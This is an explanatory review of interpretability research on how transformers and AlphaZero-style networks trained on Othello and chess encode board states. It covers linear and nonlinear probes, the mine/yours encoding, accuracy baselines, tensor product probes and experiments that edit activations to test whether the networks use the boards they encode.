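# Board states and game knowledge inside neural networks trained on chess, Othello and other games

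## The games, the networks and the methods of measurement

Neural networks trained on board games turn an input, such as a list of moves, into an output, such as the next move, by computing many intermediate values called activations. Researchers have used these activations to determine facts about the game in progress, such as which piece stands on which square, whether a king is safe, how strong the players are, and what move will probably follow two turns later. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what networks compute internally.

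Much of this research bears on a dispute about language models, the networks that learn to continue text. Critics hold that these networks memorise surface statistics, a long list of correlations between words. Others think that such a network can form a world model, an internal representation of the process behind the text, on which its predictions depend. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text, because nobody can write out the true state of the world behind a newspaper article. For a board game, a short program can replay the moves and output the board state, meaning what stands on each square and whatever else the rules need, such as whose turn it is. Researchers can then check any claim about a board inside the network against the correct board, square by square. Walker and Lyons (2026) note in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* that chess also has a fixed starting position and no element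 of chance, so a wrong board mostly reflects a failure to keep track of the moves.

### Othello and chess notation

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, the four central squares. Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* use the word "outflank" for this. The player then flips every outflanked disc, in all directions at once. A player must move if they can outflank at least one disc, and otherwise loses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

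The Federation's sample game opens with Black on C4, which outflanks the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White answers on C3, and D4, now caught on the diagonal between C3 and E5, turns white again. The move transcript, a list of the game's moves, reads "C4 C3" and does not record that D4 changed colour twice. To get the colours right, a network has to work out the consequences of each move in order. A bare list of squares also does not record lost turns, so the number of moves does not always settle who plays next.

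On a chessboard, letters a to h name the columns (files) and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows (ranks), counted from White's side. UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface, writes a move as its starting square followed by its destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. Standard algebraic notation gives the piece and its destination, so the same move is Bb5 if the piece is a bishop. Pawn moves have no piece letter, as in e4. PGN, the usual text format for whole games, lists these moves with numbers ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). A FEN string describes a single position in one line of text. It records the pieces, the side to move, two counters, and the rights to castle and to capture en passant, which depend on earlier moves. Castling is a joint move of king and rook, allowed only if neither has moved before. A pawn may capture en passant only directly after an opposing pawn's two-square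 advance. A ply is a move by one player. Elo is the rating scale for playing strength.

### Networks that receive moves and networks that receive boards

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a transcript of the moves so far. Each move is one token, the unit in which a language model takes in text, and the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 and D4 are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 human championship games, split between training and validation. The first version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, and the second's in 5.17%. Memorised games cannot explain the first version's low error rate. When Li and colleagues removed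 all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the random training set, about a quarter of the game tree, the error rate on the test games rose only to 0.02%.

Chess-GPT is the chess counterpart of Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks to predict the next character in PGN records of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary is the 32 characters that PGN needs, so a square like e4 takes two tokens. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Karvonen puts that setting at roughly 1300 Elo. The training games came from people trying to win, so the players' strategy and skill are relevant to predicting the next character, whereas Othello-GPT's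 random games contain no strategy.

AlphaZero and its relatives receive the board itself as input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes this input as a stack of 8×8 grids, with ones where a given kind of piece stands and zeros elsewhere, for the current position and the seven before it. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) sets the value scale at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

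During play, AlphaZero combines both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves with a high policy probability, positions with a high value and branches it has explored little. AlphaZero normally plays the move that the search has visited most often. It learns by playing against itself. The results of those games train the value output, and how often the search visited each move trains the policy output. The search needs the rules of chess to generate positions. AlphaZero's designers supplied those rules, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) states, whereas Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT start without any rules.

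Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version trained to match the results of searches by an earlier network. It also outputs a policy and a value, with the value given as probabilities of a win, draw or loss. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a third network that takes a board position as input, written as a FEN string, along with a candidate move. It predicts the win percentage that Stockfish 16 assigns to that move, sorted into 128 bins. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected percentage.

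Search makes play much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among engines, in which AlphaZero's policy alone reached 1777 Elo and the full system with 400 search steps per move reached 2470. But networks can also be strong without search. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, and Leela's policy network alone is rated above 2600 there. Interpretability studies usually leave out the search, so any remaining skill must come from the network's activations.

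Which findings are interesting depends on what the network receives as input. Othello-GPT never receives a board, so it must have computed any board state found in its activations. Leela receives the board directly, so the interesting findings are evaluations of the position or representations of future moves.

### Inside a transformer

All of these networks except AlphaZero are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, and this vector is the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and each layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, several attention heads carry information between tokens: a head computes, for each token, how much weight to give to every other token, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle,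 works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector $x_t$ of token $t$ changes in layer $l$ as follows:

$$a_t^{l} = x_t^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h^{l}(x^{l-1})_t, \qquad x_t^{l} = a_t^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(a_t^{l}).$$

In Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, an attention head can use information only from the current token and earlier ones, and the model makes its prediction from the last token's vector. In Leela, each token is a square of the board, and information can move between any two of the 64 squares in either direction.

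| Network | One token is | Layers | Heads per layer | Length of the running vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | a move | 8 | 8 | 512 |
| Chess-GPT | a character of PGN | 8 or 16 | 8 | 512 |
| Leela, as Jenner and colleagues studied it | a square | 15 | 24 | 768 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | a character of FEN, or the candidate move | 16 | 8 | 1,024 |

AlphaZero is a convolutional network in which each block combines information from each square and its immediate neighbours. The blocks also add their results to a running array, which researchers can examine layer by layer in much the same way.

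### Judging the board from the moves

The study of board states in networks trained on game transcripts goes back to Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, earlier titled *Learning Chess Blindfolded*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation, with one token per square, and then used the notation to test the network. If the network receives the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and then only f1, the next token has to be a destination for the bishop on f1. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the network answers g1, it is probably not tracking the piece type correctly, since bishops cannot move sideways. An answer of g2 points to a different mistake, because White's own pawn is on that square.

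The answer was legal 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000 games and 74.0% after training on 15,000. With the larger training set, the score fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a movable piece other than the one the player actually moved. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this drop to the training data, which contain sensible moves rather than all legal ones. The test therefore does not separate knowledge of the position from a sense of what people play.

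To separate them, the researchers trained further networks on transcripts with piece letters inserted before some of the moves. After the same six moves, the letter N (for knight) now prompts the network to name a square where a white knight stands, so f3 and b1 are both correct. The best of these networks named a correct square in every test case when the letter matched the piece that moved next, and in 99.6% of cases for other pieces.

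That is strong evidence of board tracking, but it comes only from the network's outputs. A network could answer the f1 question by consulting a complete internal map of the 64 squares, by searching the transcript each time for moves that touched f1 and its diagonals, or by applying many rules of thumb. Toshniwal and colleagues valued their method for needing no additional classifier, whose complexity might affect the result, but Li and colleagues pointed out that it left the form of any internal representation unexplored.

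### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. For a chess square the property has 13 possible values: empty, or one of six pieces in either colour. Karvonen used a separate probe for each square and layer, of the form

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W x),$$

where $x$ is the vector of 512 activations, $W$ is a table of learned weights and softmax turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others. A probe of this kind is linear, because it only takes weighted sums before the final conversion to probabilities. A nonlinear probe puts an intermediate layer in between and can pick up more complicated encodings. It can also do more of the work itself, which makes its success harder to interpret.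 The board is not a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe that recovers all of it must be drawing on computation that the network has already done.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Before training, Othello-GPT has random weights, and its top move is illegal 93% of the time. Yet when Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations after its first layer, the probes correctly labelled about 73% of squares as empty, black or white, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty". Random weights scramble the list of moves without erasing it, so a probe can still detect which squares have been played and must therefore hold a disc. The untrained network does not use this information to choose legal moves. A trained network may also carry information it does not use, so researchers compare their probes with probes on an untrained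 copy.

Probe results are harder to interpret when the network receives the board as input. The input already contains every property of the position, so a layer can at most make a property easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input for comparison, and they state that probing measures correlation, not causation.

Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations in the middle of a run. Suppose Chess-GPT is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 supplies a direction $d$ that stands for "my pawn is here", and Karvonen's method shifts the activations along it:

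$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

with a negative $\alpha$ to take the pawn away. The transcript stays as it was. If the network relies on this encoding, its next moves should be legal on the counterfactual board, the one without the pawn. Li and colleagues did the equivalent in Othello by adjusting the activations in small steps until their probe reported a disc of the opposite colour.

Activation patching, which needs no probe, replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on a different input, such as a position where one piece has moved. When Jenner and colleagues patch a single square in a single layer of Leela and the best move loses much of its probability, the original activations at that square held information that the choice of move depended on.

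In the Othello and chess experiments, researchers list beforehand the moves that would be legal on the altered board, then score the network's new predictions against that list. A change in the output is not enough by itself, because almost any sufficiently large disturbance will make a network play differently.

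## How the board is encoded in networks that see only moves

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside Othello-GPT with two kinds of probe, which gave very different results. Both kinds took the network's 512 activations $x$ after a given layer and labelled each square as empty, black or white:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad p_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big).$$

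The nonlinear probe's extra layer computes weighted sums of the activations and sets any negative sums to zero (ReLU). The probe then takes its final weighted sums of the results. Li and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of their pairs of activations and boards and tested them on the other 20%.

On the network trained on random games, the linear probe's lowest error rate was 20.4% of squares, after the third layer. The nonlinear probe mislabelled 11.3% of squares after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. On an untrained copy of the network, the nonlinear probe's error rate stayed near 26% at every layer, so the probe was not simply computing the board from a scrambled record of the moves.

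Li and colleagues concluded that if the network had an internal board, it did not have a simple linear form. This counted against the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each feature as a direction in their activations, so that a weighted sum can recover it. Linear features make a transformer easier to analyze, because any weighted sum of the residual stream splits into one contribution from each earlier head and layer. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recounts that his colleague Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying representation was linear and that the probe did some extra computation on it. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

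### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda came across the answer while looking at single neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black normally plays odd-numbered moves and White even-numbered ones, so in both cases the neuron was responding to an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2.

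This makes sense because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves. Swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's, so if discs are labelled as belonging to the current player or the opponent, the same computation works for both sides.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically by training linear probes on Li and colleagues' network with two sets of labels. With the labels black, white and empty, the probe was right on at most 75.0% of squares. With mine, yours and empty, accuracy rose through the network, from 90.9% at the earliest point they measured to 99.6% near the end, slightly better than the 98.7% reached by the best nonlinear probe for colours.

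Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that a linear probe works with these labels, even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

A short calculation shows why the choice of labels matters so much. For an occupied square, let $o = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $o = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s = +1$ if Black is to move and $s = -1$ if White is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product

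$$c = o \cdot s.$$

Suppose the activations contain $o$ and $s$ along two separate directions. A linear probe can only compute some $f(o,s) = a\,o + b\,s + k$, with fixed weights $a$, $b$ and $k$. The disc is black when $o$ and $s$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$, and white when they differ. Adding up $f$ over the two black cases and over the two white cases gives

$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2k, \qquad f(1,-1) + f(-1,1) = 2k.$$

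To separate the colours, $f$ would have to be higher in both black cases than in both white ones, so the first sum would have to be larger than the second. The sums are equal whatever the weights are, so no linear probe can do it. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, a standard example of a function that no weighted sum can compute. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units per square to solve it:

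$$o \cdot s = \mathrm{ReLU}(o+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-o-s) - 1.$$

Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like this. That would explain why the probe did so well on the trained network and so badly on the untrained one, because the trained network had already computed ownership and the probe only had to combine it with the side to move.

By the same reasoning, a linear probe for colour should work if it is used only on positions with the same side to move, since $s$ is then constant and colour is just ownership, possibly with the sign reversed. Nanda trained linear probes on just the odd moves or just the even moves, and they reached near-perfect accuracy. They also transferred reasonably well to the other half of the moves once he flipped their output.

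It also explains the colour probe's 75% accuracy. Empty squares are easy to detect because a disc never leaves the board once placed. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 76%, close to what the linear colour probes reached.

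Nanda and colleagues assigned the sides by odd and even move numbers, so once a player loses a turn, the labels no longer match the player to move. Their probe on an untrained network also scored only about 35%, whereas Li and colleagues got about 73% from the same kind of control. Always answering "empty" should beat 35%, so Li and colleagues' figure is the safer baseline. Neither problem affects the gap between 75% and 99.6%.

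*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second linear copy of the board elsewhere in its activations. A softmax depends only on the differences between its scores, so a three-way linear probe uses just two directions per square. One can contrast empty with occupied, for example, and the other mine with yours. The researchers trained probes on 50,000 games after layer 5 and reached 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the two directions for each square from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes scored 33%, no better than picking one of three labels at random. This rules out another linear copy at that layer, but not a nonlinear one.

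Linear probes can read more than the current board from Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues trained one to identify the discs flipped by the latest move. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both false positives and missed discs, reached 97% in the later layers. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave the network transcripts containing illegal moves. Their linear probes after layer 5 could distinguish these from legal moves, and could also tell whether an illegal move was onto an occupied square, outflanked nothing or was made out of turn. They still warn against reading too much into accurate decoding of positions, because they think a network can predict legal moves and yield a readable board while relying on memorised regularities in its training games.

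### The chess board in Chess-GPT

In chess, Karvonen had to distinguish 13 labels per square, compared with three in Othello. He followed Nanda and colleagues in treating the two sides separately. For each layer, he trained 64 linear probes on positions with White to move and another 64 on positions with Black to move.

The best probes on the 16-layer network labelled 99.6% of squares correctly, and those on the 8-layer network 99.1%. Probes on untrained copies of the two networks reached about 75%.

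Training separate probes for each side avoids the XOR problem, but it cannot show which encoding the network uses. The side to move never changes within one group of probes, so they would work just as well on a network that stored absolute colours. The evidence for a mine/yours encoding in chess is that a single set of linear probes for white and black pieces fails, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Karvonen guessed in his first write-up of the project, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the network learns one "program" for predicting a move from a board and reuses it for both players.

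The board could be read most accurately from the sixth of eight layers in the smaller network and the twelfth of sixteen in the larger one. The larger network therefore took twice as many layers to compute a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen found this a little surprising, since computing the board earlier would leave more layers for choosing the move.

Much of the 75% on untrained networks must come from empty squares. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at least half the board is always empty. On the untrained 16-layer network, the probe's F1 score was 0.82 for empty squares, about 0.48 for bishops and between 0.64 and 0.67 for kings. After training, the scores for all 13 classes were between 0.98 and 1.00. The difference between the trained and untrained networks is therefore much larger for pieces than it is in the overall percentages.

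A probe can also score well on chess by predicting that pieces are on their starting squares, since many stay there for much of the game. To check for this, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues excluded empty squares and the initial board state when scoring a linear probe, and its F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. They read the board at each period in the PGN text because the correct board is ambiguous partway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3".

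Accuracy per square can also make a board look more complete than it is. Karvonen's write-up reported 99.2%, and a commenter remarked that such a figure is consistent with getting only 50% of whole positions right. With 64 squares per board, an error rate of 0.8% comes to about one wrong square for every two boards, so about half the boards would contain an error if no board had more than one. At 99.6%, about a quarter would. Both fractions would be lower if errors clustered on the same boards.

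### How much of the accuracy is cheap

An untrained network is a useful baseline, but a rather arbitrary one, since it depends on how much of the transcript happens to survive a pass through random weights. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more explicit comparison. The researcher first decides on some simple facts about the input and trains ordinary classifiers to predict the board from those facts alone. Their accuracy is the floor, $F$. The ceiling, $C$, is the best accuracy that the full input allows, which for Othello is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The space between the two is the headroom, and a probe with accuracy $A$ recovers the share

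$$U = \frac{A - F}{C - F}.$$

A negative $U$ means that the simple facts predict the board better than the probe does.

For Othello, Garg used three sets of facts, each including the one before. The smallest contains only the move number and the square's location. The next adds whether a player played on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The largest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago, so it amounts to a record of the board on which no disc is ever flipped.

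Garg compared these floors with new probes on Li and colleagues' network, using 1,000 random games. The network's top move was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a lost turn.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy for black/white/empty | Accuracy for mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 46% | 46% |
| Move number and location of the square | 62% | 62% |
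| The same, plus recent moves | 66% | 66% |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 74% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT | 89% | 98% |

The linear probe for colours is less accurate than a classifier given only the board without flips, with a $U$ of −0.30. That classifier, which sets the floor of 80%, is nonlinear. A linear one may be a fairer comparison for a linear probe, and it also beats the probe, with 76% on the same information. The 75% that earlier researchers got for colours is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

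In the mine/yours encoding, the linear probe achieves 92% of the possible improvement over the same kind of baseline. Flips are the difficult part of tracking an Othello board, because one move can change discs at the other end of it. Knowing who placed each disc gives the right owner of an occupied square only about 65% of the time, so the probe's high accuracy must come mostly from flips that the network has already computed.

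Garg's nonlinear probe for colours recovers 45% of the headroom, while Li and colleagues' recovers roughly nine-tenths if its error rate of 1.7% is set against the same floor of 80%. The difference is probably due to the training data, since Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the accuracies as lower bounds. By that estimate, probes can recover nearly the whole board with either encoding, but with colours they need a hidden layer and more examples.

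The floor also depends on which facts count as simple. Garg acknowledges that including rules of thumb for flips would raise it and lower every score. For instance, corner discs can never be flipped, and discs surrounded by one colour may well have changed to it. The 92% is the share that remains after allowing for placement, and it does not show that the network applies the flipping rule exactly. Chess-GPT has no comparable floor, and the closest substitute is the test that excludes empty squares and the initial board.

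### Structure shared between the probe directions

A linear probe for the whole Othello board has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. Training does not require these directions to be related, so the direction for "my disc on C4" may have nothing in common with those for "my disc on C5" or "C4 is empty". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) investigated whether the directions are built from shared parts.

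Their probe is based on tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990 as a way for vectors to hold structured information. Each square $s$ gets a vector $r_s$, and each label $c$ (mine, yours or empty) gets a vector $f_c$. To record that square $s$ has label $c$, one multiplies every entry of $r_s$ by every entry of $f_c$, which gives a small table of numbers, written $r_s f_c^{\top}$. Adding up these tables for all 64 squares gives a single table $B$ for the whole board:

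$$B = \sum_{s} r_s\, f_{c(s)}^{\top}.$$

The probe works in the opposite direction. It first applies a learned linear map $M$ to the activations to get a table $B = M(x)$, and then scores each combination of square and label by

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c.$$

A softmax over a square's three scores gives its predicted label. Training sets the map $M$, the 64 square vectors and the three label vectors together.

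With square vectors of length 52 and label vectors of length 2, this probe also reached 99% accuracy after layer 7. It has 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the linear probe. Part of this reduction is trivial because, as noted above, three labels need only two directions per square, which alone would bring the linear probe down to 65,536 parameters. The rest comes from fitting 64 squares into 52 dimensions. This is more informative because it is possible only if the directions for different squares have something in common.

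Lee and colleagues tested whether compressing an ordinary linear probe would work as well as the tensor product probe. They used singular value decomposition, which gives the closest approximation to a matrix at a chosen rank. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed probe reached only 85%. It needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favors the tensor product probe, which was trained at its final size, while the linear probe was compressed after training.

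Multiplying out $M$, $r_s$ and $f_c$ in the tensor product probe recovers the original linear directions, one for each square and label. When the square vectors have the full length of 64, these directions match the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly, as expected, because at that size the tensor product probe is the linear probe written in another form. At a length of 56 the match is no longer guaranteed, but it is still close. Lee and colleagues also used their probes to edit the board state encoded in the network, about as successfully as with linear probes.

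The learned label vectors differ mainly along two axes. One separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the player's own discs from the opponent's. Nanda had used the same two contrasts.

Squares that are close on the board tend to have similar vectors, although the move tokens don't indicate which squares are adjacent. For each square with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the n squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of these were neighbours, and most of the others shared a row, column or diagonal with the original square.

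Some of this pattern could come from the games rather than the network. Neighbouring squares often fill up at similar times and flip together, and a probe that has to fit 64 squares into 52 dimensions might group them for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which they made by assigning a random vector to every combination of square and label and adding up the vectors for real Othello boards. They then measured how much of the variation in similarity between pairs of squares they could predict from the number of rows and columns between them. The share was 54% for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations and 3% for boards with randomly coloured squares. So the statistics of Othello positions produce some of the geometry, but they don't account for more than half of the Othello-GPT figure.

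Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and labels in separate parts of its activations. To use their probe, a researcher must also specify in advance that the board consists of squares and labels. Specifying such a structure is easy for Othello but much harder for a network trained on ordinary text.

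## Testing whether the network uses its encoded board

A probe can recover a board that has no effect on the network's predictions. Suppose that one part of the activations encodes the board, another part holds a shortcut for guessing legal moves, and the later layers use only the shortcut. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a case like this to explain why a definition of "world model" needs a separate condition that the network uses the model it encodes.

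### When an encoded board counts as a world model

Their definition cuts the network in two at some layer. In Othello-GPT, the first part, $f_1$, turns a move transcript from the input space $X$ into activations in a space $Z$. The second part, $f_2$, turns those activations into an output in $Y$, which holds a score for each of 60 squares. The transcript is a record of a game in progress. The definition calls the set of such games the world, $W$, and the way of recording them the observation function, $\alpha$. A world model $M$ is a simpler description of the world, in this case the board state. The activations contain it if there are functions $\varphi_1$ from $W$ to $M$ and $g$ from $Z$ to $M$ such that

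$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

where the rightmost function comes first. Here $\varphi_1$ gives the true board and $g$ is the probe, so the equation holds if the probe recovers the true board from the activations. Both functions must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for $g$. Without that limit, $g$ could compute the board by itself and almost any network would qualify.

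Under the definition, a world model also counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output. Othello-GPT's board meets both conditions, because no weighted sum of the moves gives the colours of the discs, and a list of legal moves does not determine the board.

The condition for use involves two more functions. One, $h$, picks out some aspect of the output, such as the set of moves with the highest scores. The other, $\varphi_2$, works out the same aspect from the board, so for Othello it is the rule for legal moves. The world model is "causal" if

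$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g.$$

In other words, the network's predicted moves have to be the legal moves on whatever board the probe finds in the same activations.

On ordinary games this equation holds almost automatically. If the probe gives the right board and the network predicts legal moves, both sides equal the set of legal moves, even when the later layers ignore the encoded board. This is a good reason to follow Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's advice to check the equation on activations that no real input produces, which an intervention creates. If the network uses the encoding, its predictions should then fit the altered board, even though the transcript still describes the actual game.

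A stricter version of the definition, "causally complete", requires the board alone to determine the entire output. This requirement is unreasonable for Chess-GPT, because players of different strengths choose different moves in the same position.

### Counting errors on a counterfactual board

After the moves C4 C3, Black has discs on C4, E4 and D5, White has discs on C3, D4 and E5, and Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. Suppose an intervention turns the disc on C3 black. C2 becomes illegal, because C3 was the only disc a move there would have outflanked. F6 becomes legal, because E5 and D4 now lie on a diagonal between F6 and Black's disc on C3. The legal moves on the counterfactual board are D3, E6, F5 and F6.

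Li and colleagues compare the $N$ legal moves on the counterfactual board, here $N = 4$, with the network's $N$ most probable moves. The error is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives. If the edit had no effect, the network's top four moves would still be C2, D3, E6 and F5. C2 would be a false positive and F6 a false negative, for an error of 2. If the edit worked perfectly, the error would be 0. Both lists have the same length, so each false positive is matched by a false negative and the error in a single case is always even.

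No real game can reach this board, since White always has at least three discs after the second move. Li and colleagues used 1,000 test cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with unreachable boards. The unreachable boards are a harder test, because the network cannot have memorised the legal moves for a position that never occurs.

### Two ways of editing Othello-GPT

To edit one square, Li and colleagues run the network on the transcript up to a chosen layer and take the last token's vector, $x$. They calculate a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the nonlinear probe's output is from the counterfactual board $B'$. Then they use gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, to change the activations while the weights stay fixed:

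$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

After several such steps, the probe's output matches the new board. Li and colleagues then run the next layer on the edited vector, edit its result in the same way, and repeat this up to the last layer, which produces the prediction.

They repeat the edit because the network tends to undo it. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4, and the probe found its original colour again one layer later. The flipped colour persisted after further edits. The attention heads in each layer still have access to the earlier tokens, whose vectors encode the actual game.

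Editing five layers, starting with the fourth, gave the best results. Li and colleagues suggest that starting earlier disturbs layers where the encoded board is not yet reliable, while starting later leaves too little computation to turn the edited board into new moves. They also tried penalising unintended changes to the other 63 squares, but this did not clearly help.

Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single addition at each layer, $x' = x + \alpha d$. Karvonen later used the same kind of shift in chess. They take $d$ from their linear probe, which has a direction for each square and label. To turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player to move, they add the "mine" direction for its square. They can also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, although discs never leave the board in a real game.

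| Change to the encoded board | Experiment | Error without an edit | Gradient descent | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | | 0.11 |

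An average error of 0.12 over 1,000 cases adds up to 120. Each case with a mistake adds at least 2 to that total, so at most 60 cases contained a mistake and at least 94% were perfect. By the same reasoning, at least 97% of the unreachable boards and 99% of the erasures were perfect. The edits changed the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average, so most of a network's predictions would be right even if the edit had no effect on them. The "without an edit" column already accounts for this.

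Li and colleagues also tested which squares a prediction depends on by editing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the network's top predicted move dropped. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move outflanks several discs in a line, only the nearest one had an effect, as the rules imply. On the counterfactual board above, F6 outflanks E5 and D4. F6 would be illegal if E5 turned black, but it would still outflank E5 if only D4 did. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, presumably because strong players consider more than legality.

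### Deleting a chess piece

According to Karvonen, earlier attempts to edit the Othello-GPT trained on human games had worked poorly. He suspected that its training set was too small and tried the method on Chess-GPT, which was trained on about 120 times as many human games.

In each of 5,000 positions, he deleted the piece that the network was about to move, such as the white pawn on c2, by subtracting the piece's direction at several layers. He then drew five moves from the edited network according to its probabilities and checked whether they were legal on the board without that piece.

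| Network | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | piece subtracted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | piece subtracted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

When the network is not edited, only about 41% of its moves are legal on the edited board, because it usually moves the piece that Karvonen deleted. Editing the network also lowers the share of its moves that are legal on the original board. Some moves are legal only after the deletion. For example, a white queen on d3 can move to c2 only when the pawn on c2 is gone. Of the edited 16-layer network's moves, 92.0% were legal on the edited board and 85.4% were legal on the original one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board.

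Two of Karvonen's observations help explain the remaining 8%. One is that the edit has side effects. After he deleted the pawn on c2, the probe no longer detected it, but the positions of the other pawns also became less distinct. Some overlap between the directions is unavoidable because the residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Thirteen labels per square require 12 directions, as Othello's three require two, so 64 squares would need 768. Subtracting one piece is therefore likely to disturb the encoding of others.

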